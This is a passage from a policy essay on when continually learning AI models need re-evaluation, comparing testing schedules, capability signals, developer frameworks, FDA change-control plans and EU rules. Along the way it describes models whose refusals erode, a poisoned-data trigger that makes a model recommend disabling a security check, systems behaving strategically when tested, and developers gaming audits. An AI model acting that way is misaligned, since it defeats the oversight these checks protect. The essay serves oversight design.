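Unannounced tests make this kind of preparation harder, but random timing can leave harmful shifts unnoticed for longer. Suppose an outside body draws lots every day, with a 1 in 182 chance of ordering a re-evaluation. This averages two tests a year, the same as testing every 182 days, but a harmful shift goes unnoticed for an average of 182 days instead of 91 because it is more likely to fall in a long gap between tests than in a short one. About 13% of gaps last more than a year.

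The table compares four schedules, ignoring the time that testing takes.

| Schedule | Re-evaluations a year | Average delay in finding a shift | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 182 days | 2 | 91 days | 182 days |
| One random date in each 182-day period | 2 | 106 days | Almost 364 days |
| A 1 in 182 chance each day | 2 | 182 days | No limit |
| A 1 in 182 chance each day, and always by day 182 | 3.2 | 76 days | 182 days |

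If each period has one random test date, a developer tested in the first week knows it won't be tested again until the next period starts. The last schedule avoids such quiet periods and still keeps a firm limit on the time between tests. But it needs about 60% more assessments than the fixed schedule, and the same number at regular intervals would find a shift after 58 days on average instead of 76. Unpredictable dates justify the extra 18 days only if developers would otherwise prepare for the test.

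Surprise is also difficult to arrange for a full re-evaluation, because expert red-teamers have to be booked in advance and the developer has to give them access. It may be better to fix the date and choose the version to test at random. The developer would save every version it serves and, on the day each is released, give the auditor its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that makes it practically impossible to substitute a different file later. At the end of six months, the auditor would pick one saved version at random and test both it and the current version.

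If the developer had cleaned up its model for the final two weeks, the randomly chosen version would have a 92% chance of predating the clean-up. Saving 182 versions of the hypothetical model takes about 25 terabytes, which is inexpensive for a company that trains such models. The second assessment costs far more, but it could start with the tests most likely to reveal a difference between the two versions and continue only if one appears.

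## Triggers based on signs of new capabilities

A capability signal is evidence that a model may be able to do something its last assessment didn't find. It can come at any time from a benchmark result, a user's complaint, an accident or a paper about a different model. A trigger based on such signals requires a full re-evaluation once the evidence is strong enough, whereas a calendar trigger fires on its date whatever the model has learned. The evidence often relates more directly to real harm than weights, compute or dates do, but it is seldom a number that can be compared with a threshold, so someone has to interpret it.

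### Where the signals come from

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a model that learns every day, not measurements.

| Signal | Who sees it first | Likely delay | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump on an ordinary benchmark | The developer's engineers | Hours or days | The model has seen the questions, or the gain has nothing to do with danger |
| Unusual patterns in usage logs | The developer's monitoring staff | Days or weeks | False flags hide rare misuse |
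| Incident and near-miss reports | Users, victims, journalists or regulators | Weeks or months | Most events go unreported, and the cause may lie outside the model |
| Red-team and bug-bounty findings | Hired testers or outside hackers | Weeks | The attack may have worked on the evaluated snapshot too |
| Research on a similar model | Academics or other developers | Months | The result may not replicate or carry over |

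Benchmark jumps are the quickest signal because developers already run ordinary benchmarks to see whether an update improved the product. An engineer would notice the same day if scores rose as much as they did in the MIT experiment. A gain in mathematics is a good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests early, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has also become better at something dangerous, such as breaking into networks.

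Usage logs record what people do with a model, but serious misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and in ten of them the model gives real help with an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,009 flags, nine of them correct. If the number of harmful conversations triples, the number of flags rises to about 1,027. The daily count varies by about 32 either way by chance, so nobody would spot the change without reading the flagged conversations.

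Incident reports arrive late because most people who see something go wrong don't report it. If a model causes two incidents a month and one in 20 gets reported, the first report takes ten months to arrive on average. Reports of near misses shorten the wait because near misses are more common. With ten near misses for every incident and the same reporting rate, the first report of either kind takes just under a month on average.

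Red-teamers and bug-bounty hunters, whom a company pays for each flaw they find, deliberately look for problems. If few of them were looking in a given month, finding no problems is only weak evidence that there are none. Anthropic uses both groups, along with threat intelligence, to continually assess how easily people can get round its models' safeguards. It aims to make its internal red team better at finding ways to do this than all its bounty participants combined.

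Outside research can change the estimate of a model's risk even when the model stays the same. For example, Fan and colleagues reported gains from editing weights directly. A developer that had assumed such gains were impossible has reason to reconsider its safety margin, even before anyone replicates the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more.

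When a report includes the prompts that caused the problem, the developer can run them on both the evaluated snapshot and the current weights. If the problem appears only with the current weights, the updates have probably changed the model and the old assessment is out of date. If it appears with both, the evaluators missed it. The same tests would probably miss it again, so the re-evaluation needs new ones.

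### From the first report to a decision

A sign of new capabilities can trigger a re-test only if it reaches someone with the power to order one. OpenAI may learn of a possible safety incident from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets and report forms, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platforms. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and a response team looks for the cause. OpenAI uses these investigations in its risk assessments, together with outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and experience with its other models. OpenAI does not say how many incidents, or how severe, would make a new assessment mandatory.

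The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how long the first steps of a response can take. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems and a rewrite of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

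The hypothetical model would have gone through nine updates between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding, and 38 before the announcement. The case shows only that an incident signal can be slow, even when the victim has gone public and the developer is running the agents itself. It is not evidence of weights changing after release, because the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation.

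Confirming a signal takes time too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it announced on 1 September, 25 days after the warning, that the model met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). At the time of the warning, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls, without waiting for proof. The operator of a learning model could likewise stop updates as soon as a serious signal arrives, which would also keep the model from changing while evaluators test it.

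### From fixed criteria to judgement at Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two fixed criteria for comprehensive testing, one based on effective compute and one on elapsed time. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. For example, the officer could respond to a worrying bug report even if the model met neither criterion. The officer couldn't use this discretion to cancel an assessment that either criterion required.

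In version 3.4, Anthropic relies on judgement for the decision itself. Outside its regular Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (a model in a sensitive position sabotaging its operators' work) and automated research.
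- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic had already moved away from tests chosen in advance in October 2024, saying that they may miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. Its experience with the threshold for automated research supports that decision. Anthropic revised that threshold's definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the idea has been hard to make measurable.

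These rules suit a company that releases finished models better than one whose models keep learning. Anthropic makes the public comparison when it deploys a model, and it is unclear whether a daily update to a model already in service counts as a deployment. The comparison is also with every model Anthropic has analysed, so an older, weaker model could learn enough to match the company's best one without requiring a new analysis, even though its safeguards were designed for a less capable system.

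For an internal model, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when the model changes. If the model changes on 1 March and Anthropic reaches its conclusion on 30 April, it has until 30 May to publish. In both cases Anthropic must publish an analysis, which may draw on new tests but is not a full re-evaluation.

### What judgement gains and loses

A person can combine signals that are each too weak to cross a threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a model has gained a dangerous skill since its assessment. A benchmark jump is three times as likely if the model has gained the skill as if it hasn't, a particular bug-bounty finding is four times as likely, and a new paper is twice as likely. Separately, these signals raise the chance to about 14%, 17% and 10%. Together, if they are independent, they multiply the odds by 24 and raise the chance to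 about 56%, but a rule that required one signal alone to raise it to 50% would not trigger a re-test.

The multiplication overstates the strength of the combined evidence if the signals share a cause, such as a paper that prompted bounty hunters to try its method. An experienced evaluator can allow for this, and can also respond to kinds of evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the rule. Judgement can therefore follow risk more closely than any of the fixed measures.

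Outsiders can't easily check a trigger that depends on a developer concluding that its model is significantly more capable. They can see that six months have passed, but a finding that the model isn't significantly more capable may rest on careful work, a quick guess or no assessment at all. They also can't see a delay in reaching the conclusion, because the deadline for re-testing depends on when the developer reaches it.

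Relying on the developer's judgement also gives it a motive to overlook signs of new capabilities. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have required very burdensome protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. Publishing an analysis is much less burdensome, which weakens the motive. A mandatory full re-evaluation falls in between, since it takes weeks of expert time and may delay further updates.

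A company could fix some of this by recording each decision not to re-test, the signals it considered and its reasons, so that a later reviewer can compare the record with what happened. Anthropic already lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few managers to ignore a signal that others have seen.

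Outside assessors with access to the company could go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot the company has started with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI systems. They independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, and the arrangements include an on-site workplace and a procedure for disputes. An embedded assessor could see a warning that never reached the public, but this helps with re-testing only if the assessor can also ask why nobody acted on it.

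Another remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the developer. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. A re-testing policy could similarly require a full re-evaluation unless the developer explains in writing, within a set time such as a week, why the signal doesn't indicate a new capability. The developer then couldn't avoid a test by ignoring the signal.

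### Google DeepMind's test and OpenAI's signals

Google DeepMind has a more explicit test for later versions of a model. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company commits to assessing a new frontier model for critical capabilities, meaning those that could lead to severe harm without extra protection, before its first external release. It allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another such assessment if it meets two conditions:

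- It has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
- Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google DeepMind compares the new version with the last one that went through a critical capability assessment, so the baseline doesn't shift with each small update. It considers general benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size and origin. To check the second condition, it may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It makes the comparison when a post-training run is complete, but a model that learns continuously has no obvious point when training ends.

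Both conditions concern capability, so CodeBot would meet neither if it had only become more willing to share what it already knew, even though users could obtain more harmful help than before. The two-part test wouldn't detect this change, but Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release, which might reveal it.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment. In the earlier forecasting example, the danger threshold was 60 and the model gained 2.5 points a month, so a developer that tests every six months should set the alert at 45 or lower. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too cautious, but a developer could also use it to put off a re-test.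 A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that it still depends on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI considers a wider range of signals but has a less definite rule for acting on them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it becomes available outside the company. A model that learns after release has already been through both reviews. OpenAI says its risk assessment may continue after deployment, which permits a re-test but doesn't require one.

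When OpenAI approves a model, it documents why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Those conditions could become triggers for re-testing. For CodeBot, one might be that an outside tester obtains a working exploit for a well-protected system. The developer would give the list to an auditor on the day of release and would have to re-test as soon as any condition was met. An outsider could then check whether a re-test was due almost as easily as if it were set for a fixed date, but the list would cover only conditions its writers had foreseen.

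In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more numerical approach for the whole industry, with shared capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* by РБК-Україна. OpenAI considers perplexity the nearest thing to a model's "IQ" but would combine it with other tests. It accepts that no measure of intelligence shows that a model is controllable.

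Perplexity alone is too broad a measure to detect narrow learning. It is e raised to the model's average prediction error per token, measured in nats. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 10 studies a dangerous subject that makes up one ten-thousandth of the test text, and its error on those passages falls by 0.5 nats. Its average error falls by 0.00005 nats, and its perplexity drops to about 9.9995. A threshold on overall perplexity may separate one generation of models from the next, but it would miss what a single model learned in a laboratory.

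### Forecasting where a learning model is heading

All these signals appear after a model has changed, or after someone has found out that it could do more than its evaluators thought. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose forecasting the change instead. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let each one learn from a different series of interactions. They would then use these learning histories to train a "predictive monitor" to forecast how the deployed system will change.

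The interactions in the sandbox can come from three sources. Evaluators can write them, which allows deliberate attacks and systematic comparisons. Simulated users can respond to the system, so that its behaviour affects what it sees next, as in real use. The system can also choose what to do next, though it may behave strategically if it detects that it is being tested. The feedback it learns from can follow fixed rules, imitate human reactions or come from the system's own reflections.

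At regular intervals the evaluators suspend learning and test the system. For CodeBot, they might simulate security researchers who object to refusals, pause after every ten updates, and measure both its skill at exploitation and how often it refuses. Each history then gives a set of examples with three parts: the system's state at one time, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. The monitor learns to predict the last part from the other two:

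b̂<sub>t+h</sub> = f(z<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t+1</sub>, …, x<sub>t+h</sub>)

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the system's state, including its weights and any memory, the x terms are the upcoming inputs, and h is how far ahead the monitor predicts. The output b̂ is a "behavioural profile", a short description of the system's capabilities and propensities. The monitor could also predict a single feature, such as whether a particular capability will exceed a limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues want it to report each forecast's uncertainty, and to flag when the system becomes harder to predict or when its inputs look like an attempt at manipulation.

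A rule could require re-testing when the forecast probability of a dangerous profile passes a limit. This is the only trigger that lets the invented model's four-week assessment finish before the change arrives, provided the forecast looks at least 28 updates ahead. But nobody knows the next 28 days of user data, so the monitor has to predict the users as well. If CodeBot starts to refuse less, for example, it may attract people who want that, and their feedback then pushes it to refuse even less.

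The profile also leaves out the tools the system can use and specific facts it knows, such as a memorised password. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat these as separate from the system's general traits. A monitor that forecast only traits could miss Wilf-Townsend's pharmaceutical example, where the danger might lie in a few secret results rather than a general improvement at chemistry.

A large sandbox takes a lot of compute. Running 300 histories of 180 daily updates each on the invented model would take 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 18% of its original training compute, not including the simulated users and the tests. A developer could reduce this with shorter histories or a smaller model, but would then have to show that the forecasts still apply to the deployed model.

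### Small differences and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that might defeat the forecasts. One is the possibility, mentioned earlier, that learning is chaotic. In a chaotic system a small difference δ<sub>0</sub> between two states grows roughly as δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Forecasts become useless when the difference reaches the largest error anyone can accept, Δ, which happens at

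t* = ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>) / λ

Suppose λ is 0.1 per update, the monitor measures the state to within 0.001, and the largest acceptable error is 0.1. The forecast then stays within that error for about 46 updates. Measuring the state ten times more precisely adds only 23 updates. Weather forecasters face the same problem, since they know the equations well but can't measure the atmosphere exactly.

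Randomness in the learning process doesn't remove the difficulty, because random systems can also amplify small differences. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite no measurement of λ for a continually learning language model of this kind, so the figure of 46 updates is only an illustration.

The other obstacle is that learning may lead to several stable end states. In dynamical systems theory, such a state is called an attractor, a region that nearby histories move towards and then stay in. CodeBot might settle into cautious behaviour with most groups of users and permissive behaviour with a few. User feedback could make either behaviour harder to change, because people reward the kind of answer they have come to expect. Sandbox histories that all start in similar conditions might reach only the cautious outcome.

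One bad history proves that a dangerous end state exists. Safe histories can't rule one out, but testing more of them slowly lowers the limit on how common bad endings could be. If 300 independent histories all end safely, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. For a product that gives each of a million users a separately learning copy, 1% is still 10,000 copies. Reducing the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 histories. These limits apply only if the sandbox resembles real use.

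Attackers make both obstacles worse because they don't have to behave like ordinary users. An attacker could search for a rare sequence of inputs that moves a system into a dangerous end state, or into a region where the monitor can no longer predict its behavior. The system could stay dangerous long after the attacker has left.

Most of the scheme is still a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own and cite only one working monitor. That monitor, by Bigelow and colleagues, uses a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context window. The language model's weights stay fixed, so this work doesn't show that anyone can forecast the effect of weight updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with systems that already learn in context or from stored notes.

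They also suggest choosing learning methods that are easier to forecast. With a "contractive" update rule, two slightly different copies become more alike as they learn. If each update shrank the difference by 5%, less than a tenth would remain after 46 updates. "Gated adaptation" stops a system from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts are reliable. In the chaotic example, the developer would have to halt the system's learning within 46 updates, even if no signal had appeared.

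## Rules that let declared changes through and require new testing for the rest

The triggers described so far apply to every update, whatever its purpose. A developer can instead declare in advance which changes it will make and how it will check each one. A regulator reviews the declaration along with the product, and the developer can then make the declared changes without another review. Any other significant change requires a new assessment. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* calls the declared set a "predefined envelope of acceptable change".

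### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer of medical devices normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on plans for AI devices. Like the FDA's 2024 edition, it asks for three parts:

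- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also covers how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will deliver updates and monitor the results.
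- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a few specific changes that they can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. Declaring that the model will get better is not specific enough.

A listed change still needs a new submission if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer carries out a planned retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. The manufacturer likely needs a new submission before it can release the update. Departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device or an injunction.

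The baseline stays fixed under these rules. A company seeking to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't widen it a little at a time.

### A patient monitor that learned something extra

Another FDA example is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the monitor catches, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without a new submission.

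The FDA leaves the figures blank, but it is easy to see what such a test involves. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer wants an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, and accepts a 5% chance of passing one that is three points worse. The number of unstable episodes it needs for each version is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03²

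or about 1,240. Like the stricter of the two rules for canary evaluations, this test makes the manufacturer rule out a harmful change.

In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that the false-alarm rate and sensitivity haven't changed, but that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan didn't include prediction or any method for testing it.

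A planned training run can therefore produce an unintended ability. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to add the ability to the device's approved uses. Basing the requirement on approved uses makes sense for a monitor, since a prediction that isn't displayed can't mislead a nurse. It would be a poor rule for a general-purpose model, whose users can exploit any ability they discover, whether or not the developer advertises it.

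A change of users can also fall outside a plan. In an FDA example, the plan for software that helps doctors assess skin lesions lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. A version for patients needs a new submission, even if it gives the same analysis. A trigger based on weights or compute would not detect this change.

### How often manufacturers use these plans

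In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for (the three parts above and a plan for notifying users).

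Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025 alone. That makes 50 devices in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the studies can't all have counted the same way. Poor records may be part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans in the preprint, the FDA's database didn't match the device's summary.

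It is unclear whether any authorised plan covers automatic learning while a device is in use. The FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can change. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock their models once a device is on the market.

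Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, did have an update go through a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer retrained a locked model and tested it on patients whose data it hadn't used for training. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.) For subgroups of patients, however, the protocol compares each update with the previous version. For a first update, the previous version is the original device, but small losses in a subgroup could add up over several updates.

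### Turning a plan into numbers

A plan can determine when to re-test a model only if it sets definite limits, and outsiders rarely see those limits. According to the preprint on radiology devices, the public summaries contain no predefined drift thresholds for retraining. Afdideh and colleagues also argue that regulators tell manufacturers what to do without specifying which measurements should prompt an update or a return to an earlier version.

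AEGIS tests each retrained medical model and then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It has a separate alarm for the version already in use. In a trial with a model that predicts sepsis, the original sensitivity was 0.723, and AEGIS allowed a fall of up to 0.015. One constructed update scored 0.702, which would have passed a rule with only an absolute minimum of 0.66. AEGIS sent it for review because it was 0.021 below the original.

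AEGIS also compares new patients' data with earlier patients' data. At its lower threshold, it detected a real switch from one hospital's patients to another's every time in batches of 500 or more, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the first hospital. This check can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative.

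China has a more explicit statistical rule for medical devices. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the Chinese regulator doesn't allow devices to learn during use. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data needs a new review if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. That version is a sound baseline, but whether a difference is significant depends heavily on the number of test cases. With 100 cases per version, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87% has only about a 10% chance of being significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 cases, a measured change of 0.9 percentage points in either direction would require a review. A margin based on medical importance, as in the FDA's monitor example, avoids both problems.

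### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the legal requirements, and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification." Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes already recorded in its technical documentation. As with an FDA plan, the provider has to determine these changes before the first assessment.

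Afdideh and colleagues note that the definition of a substantial modification is still unclear, and that the EU has no approval process equivalent to the FDA's. Medical devices must also comply with a separate regulation. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that this regulation has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after deployment, and says any significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment. A manufacturer could therefore declare a change under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under medical device law. The paper warns that this uncertainty may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

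### Trigger points and material changes for general-purpose models

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has to assess that risk continuously. Providers of general-purpose models don't submit a list of permitted changes.

The European Commission's Code of Practice divides this continuing assessment into lighter tests and full assessments. The provider runs the lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at "trigger points", which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses to answer, or what tools it can use. The provider has to justify its choice of trigger points in a safety framework, and it may have to run a full assessment if the lighter tests, monitoring or incident reports raise concerns.

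Apart from the six-monthly update, the provider must update its report on the model, and base the update on a full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions the provider listed in its report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or new tools.
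- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or evaluators have much better methods.

This list covers more than an FDA plan does, including changes in propensity and evidence from other models. But "materially" has no numerical threshold, so a provider could let CodeBot's harmful compliance rise from 1% to 3% and argue that the increase wasn't material.

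If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it has to finish the full assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It isn't obvious which deadline applies to a model that learns every day. If each update is a deliberate change, the provider has to establish whether it is material before releasing it. If the only deliberate change was the decision to switch learning on, a material change could reach users before anyone had assessed it.

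METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives examples of events that could trigger testing. Its hypothetical developer runs lighter tests during development after every doubling of effective compute and every phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. METR doesn't present these triggers as its recommendation, and it leaves the justification for each one blank.

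These trigger points would need adjusting for the invented model. If every daily update counted as a phase of post-training, the developer would have to run the lighter tests every day, which is feasible for a canary evaluation but not for any test that needs experts.

Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025) points out that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the AI Act. The FDA has to authorise a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas a company following the Code chooses its own trigger points and notifies the AI Office of the framework that contains them.

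### Why declared changes suit narrow products

A well-written plan is fairly easy to check. An inspector can compare each update with the list and each result with its pass mark, without judging whether a model has changed "significantly". The inspector needs the company's records to do this, because manufacturers document changes under a plan in their own files instead of sending each one to the FDA for approval. A failing plan could also go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices, which concluded that the FDA's reporting system can't capture a gradual decline in performance because it isn't a reportable event.

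The main way to game the rule is to write a broad plan with easy tests. A developer that could declare "routine improvements from user feedback" would never have to re-test. Review before release makes this much harder if the reviewer rejects vague entries. The Code gives less protection because a company can start using its trigger points without the AI Office's authorisation.

How well a plan covers risk depends on the product. A patient monitor does one job, and most of the harm it could do comes from missed episodes and false alarms, which the manufacturer measures. A general-purpose model can do harm through abilities and behaviors unrelated to the purpose of an update. If a developer had declared the training used by Betley and colleagues as ordinary coding practice and checked only whether the code still worked, the model could have passed despite its emergent misalignment.

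Testing for more side effects quickly increases the number of cases needed. Suppose a plan covers 20 separate behaviours, each with the same 90% baseline and three-point margin as the monitor. With 1,240 cases per behaviour, an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20, if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 90% takes about 3,500 cases per behaviour, or 70,000 for each update. A model updated daily would still fail about 36 times a year by chance.

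### What a general-purpose developer could declare

The best reply to this objection is that a developer doesn't have to predict every effect of an update. It can declare what the model will learn from and which parts of it may change, and then list behaviours that must stay the same. Wilf-Townsend asks whether regulators could permit some kinds of learning and not others, and suggests that they may want to regulate how developers allow their models to change. A plan for CodeBot might look like this:

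| What the developer declares | How it checks | What requires a full re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBot learns only from edits to ordinary code | An auditor inspects a sample of the training data | Training on discussions of exploits or on complaints about refusals |
| Only one small added component changes | A program compares all other weights with the snapshot | A change to any other weight |
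| Coding skill may improve, but not skill at exploitation | The developer runs coding tasks and exploitation exercises | A gain in exploitation above the margin |
| Refusals and answers to unrelated questions stay the same | The developer runs a fixed set and a secret set of prompts | A rise in harmful answers above the margin |

The rules in the first two rows would have excluded much of what went wrong in Barez's example. They are also harder to game than a promise about behaviour, because an auditor with the data and weights can check them directly. If the added component is small enough, the developer might also be able to certify it.

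Learning from permitted data can still have unintended effects. Even a rank-one adapter, a very small added component, can produce emergent misalignment. The tests in the third and fourth rows would have to catch such a failure, but they cover only the behaviours somebody thought to list. The plan makes side effects less likely by reducing the number of ways the model can change, but it leaves the unlisted ones untested.

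A plan like this is more convincing for CodeBot than for the general-purpose model underneath it. CodeBot's developer can exclude conversations about chemistry without making the product worse. The developer of a general-purpose assistant wants it to learn from chemists, lawyers and security researchers, so a list of permitted subjects would either include dangerous ones or exclude much of what the developer wants the model to learn.

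Plans are even harder to apply if each user has a copy that learns separately. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could lead regulators to examine individual copies. The FDA already asks manufacturers to declare whether updates will differ between hospitals or patients, and which local conditions justify the differences. That is manageable for a few hundred hospitals, but if the invented model had a million copies that updated daily, running just the 770-prompt canary on each would keep roughly 1,600 processors busy around the clock.

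## Combining triggers into one re-testing rule

None of the triggers is at once easy to check, hard to game and closely tied to risk. The table gives the main reason for each judgement and also includes the rule that lets declared changes through.

| Basis for re-testing | Can an outsider check it? | Is it hard to game? | Does it follow risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the snapshot | Yes, because anyone with both weight files can repeat the calculation | No, because a penalty term can hold it down | Weakly, because harmful and harmless training can move the weights equally far |
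| Update compute | Mostly, because token counts and hardware records check each other | Partly, because the developer chooses what to count | Weakly, because a few thousand tokens can undo refusals |
| Canary evaluation | Partly, because an outsider can send prompts but can't run the developer's own tests | Partly, because secret prompts stay secret only until someone uses them | Well, but only for the behaviours it covers |
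| Elapsed time | Yes, because a date is public | Mostly, because nobody can delay a date | Hardly, because the date is the same whatever the model learns |
| Capability signals | Partly, because many reports stay inside the company | No, because the developer decides when the evidence is strong enough | Well, but often late, because the evidence comes from use |
| Declared changes | Yes, because an inspector can compare each update with the list | Only if a reviewer rejects vague entries | Well for narrow products, because they have fewer side effects to test |

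The triggers have different weaknesses, so one can cover some of what another misses. How much a combination helps depends on what goes wrong.

### Three changes to the invented model

The invented 70-billion-weight model learns from 50 million tokens a day. Suppose one of these changes begins the day after its assessment:

- (a) The model's refusals weaken, and the share of harmful requests it complies with rises from 1% by 0.05 percentage points a day.
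- (b) One day's data includes 200 bad examples, which teach the model to recommend turning off a security check whenever someone uses a particular rare programming language. No canary covers that language.
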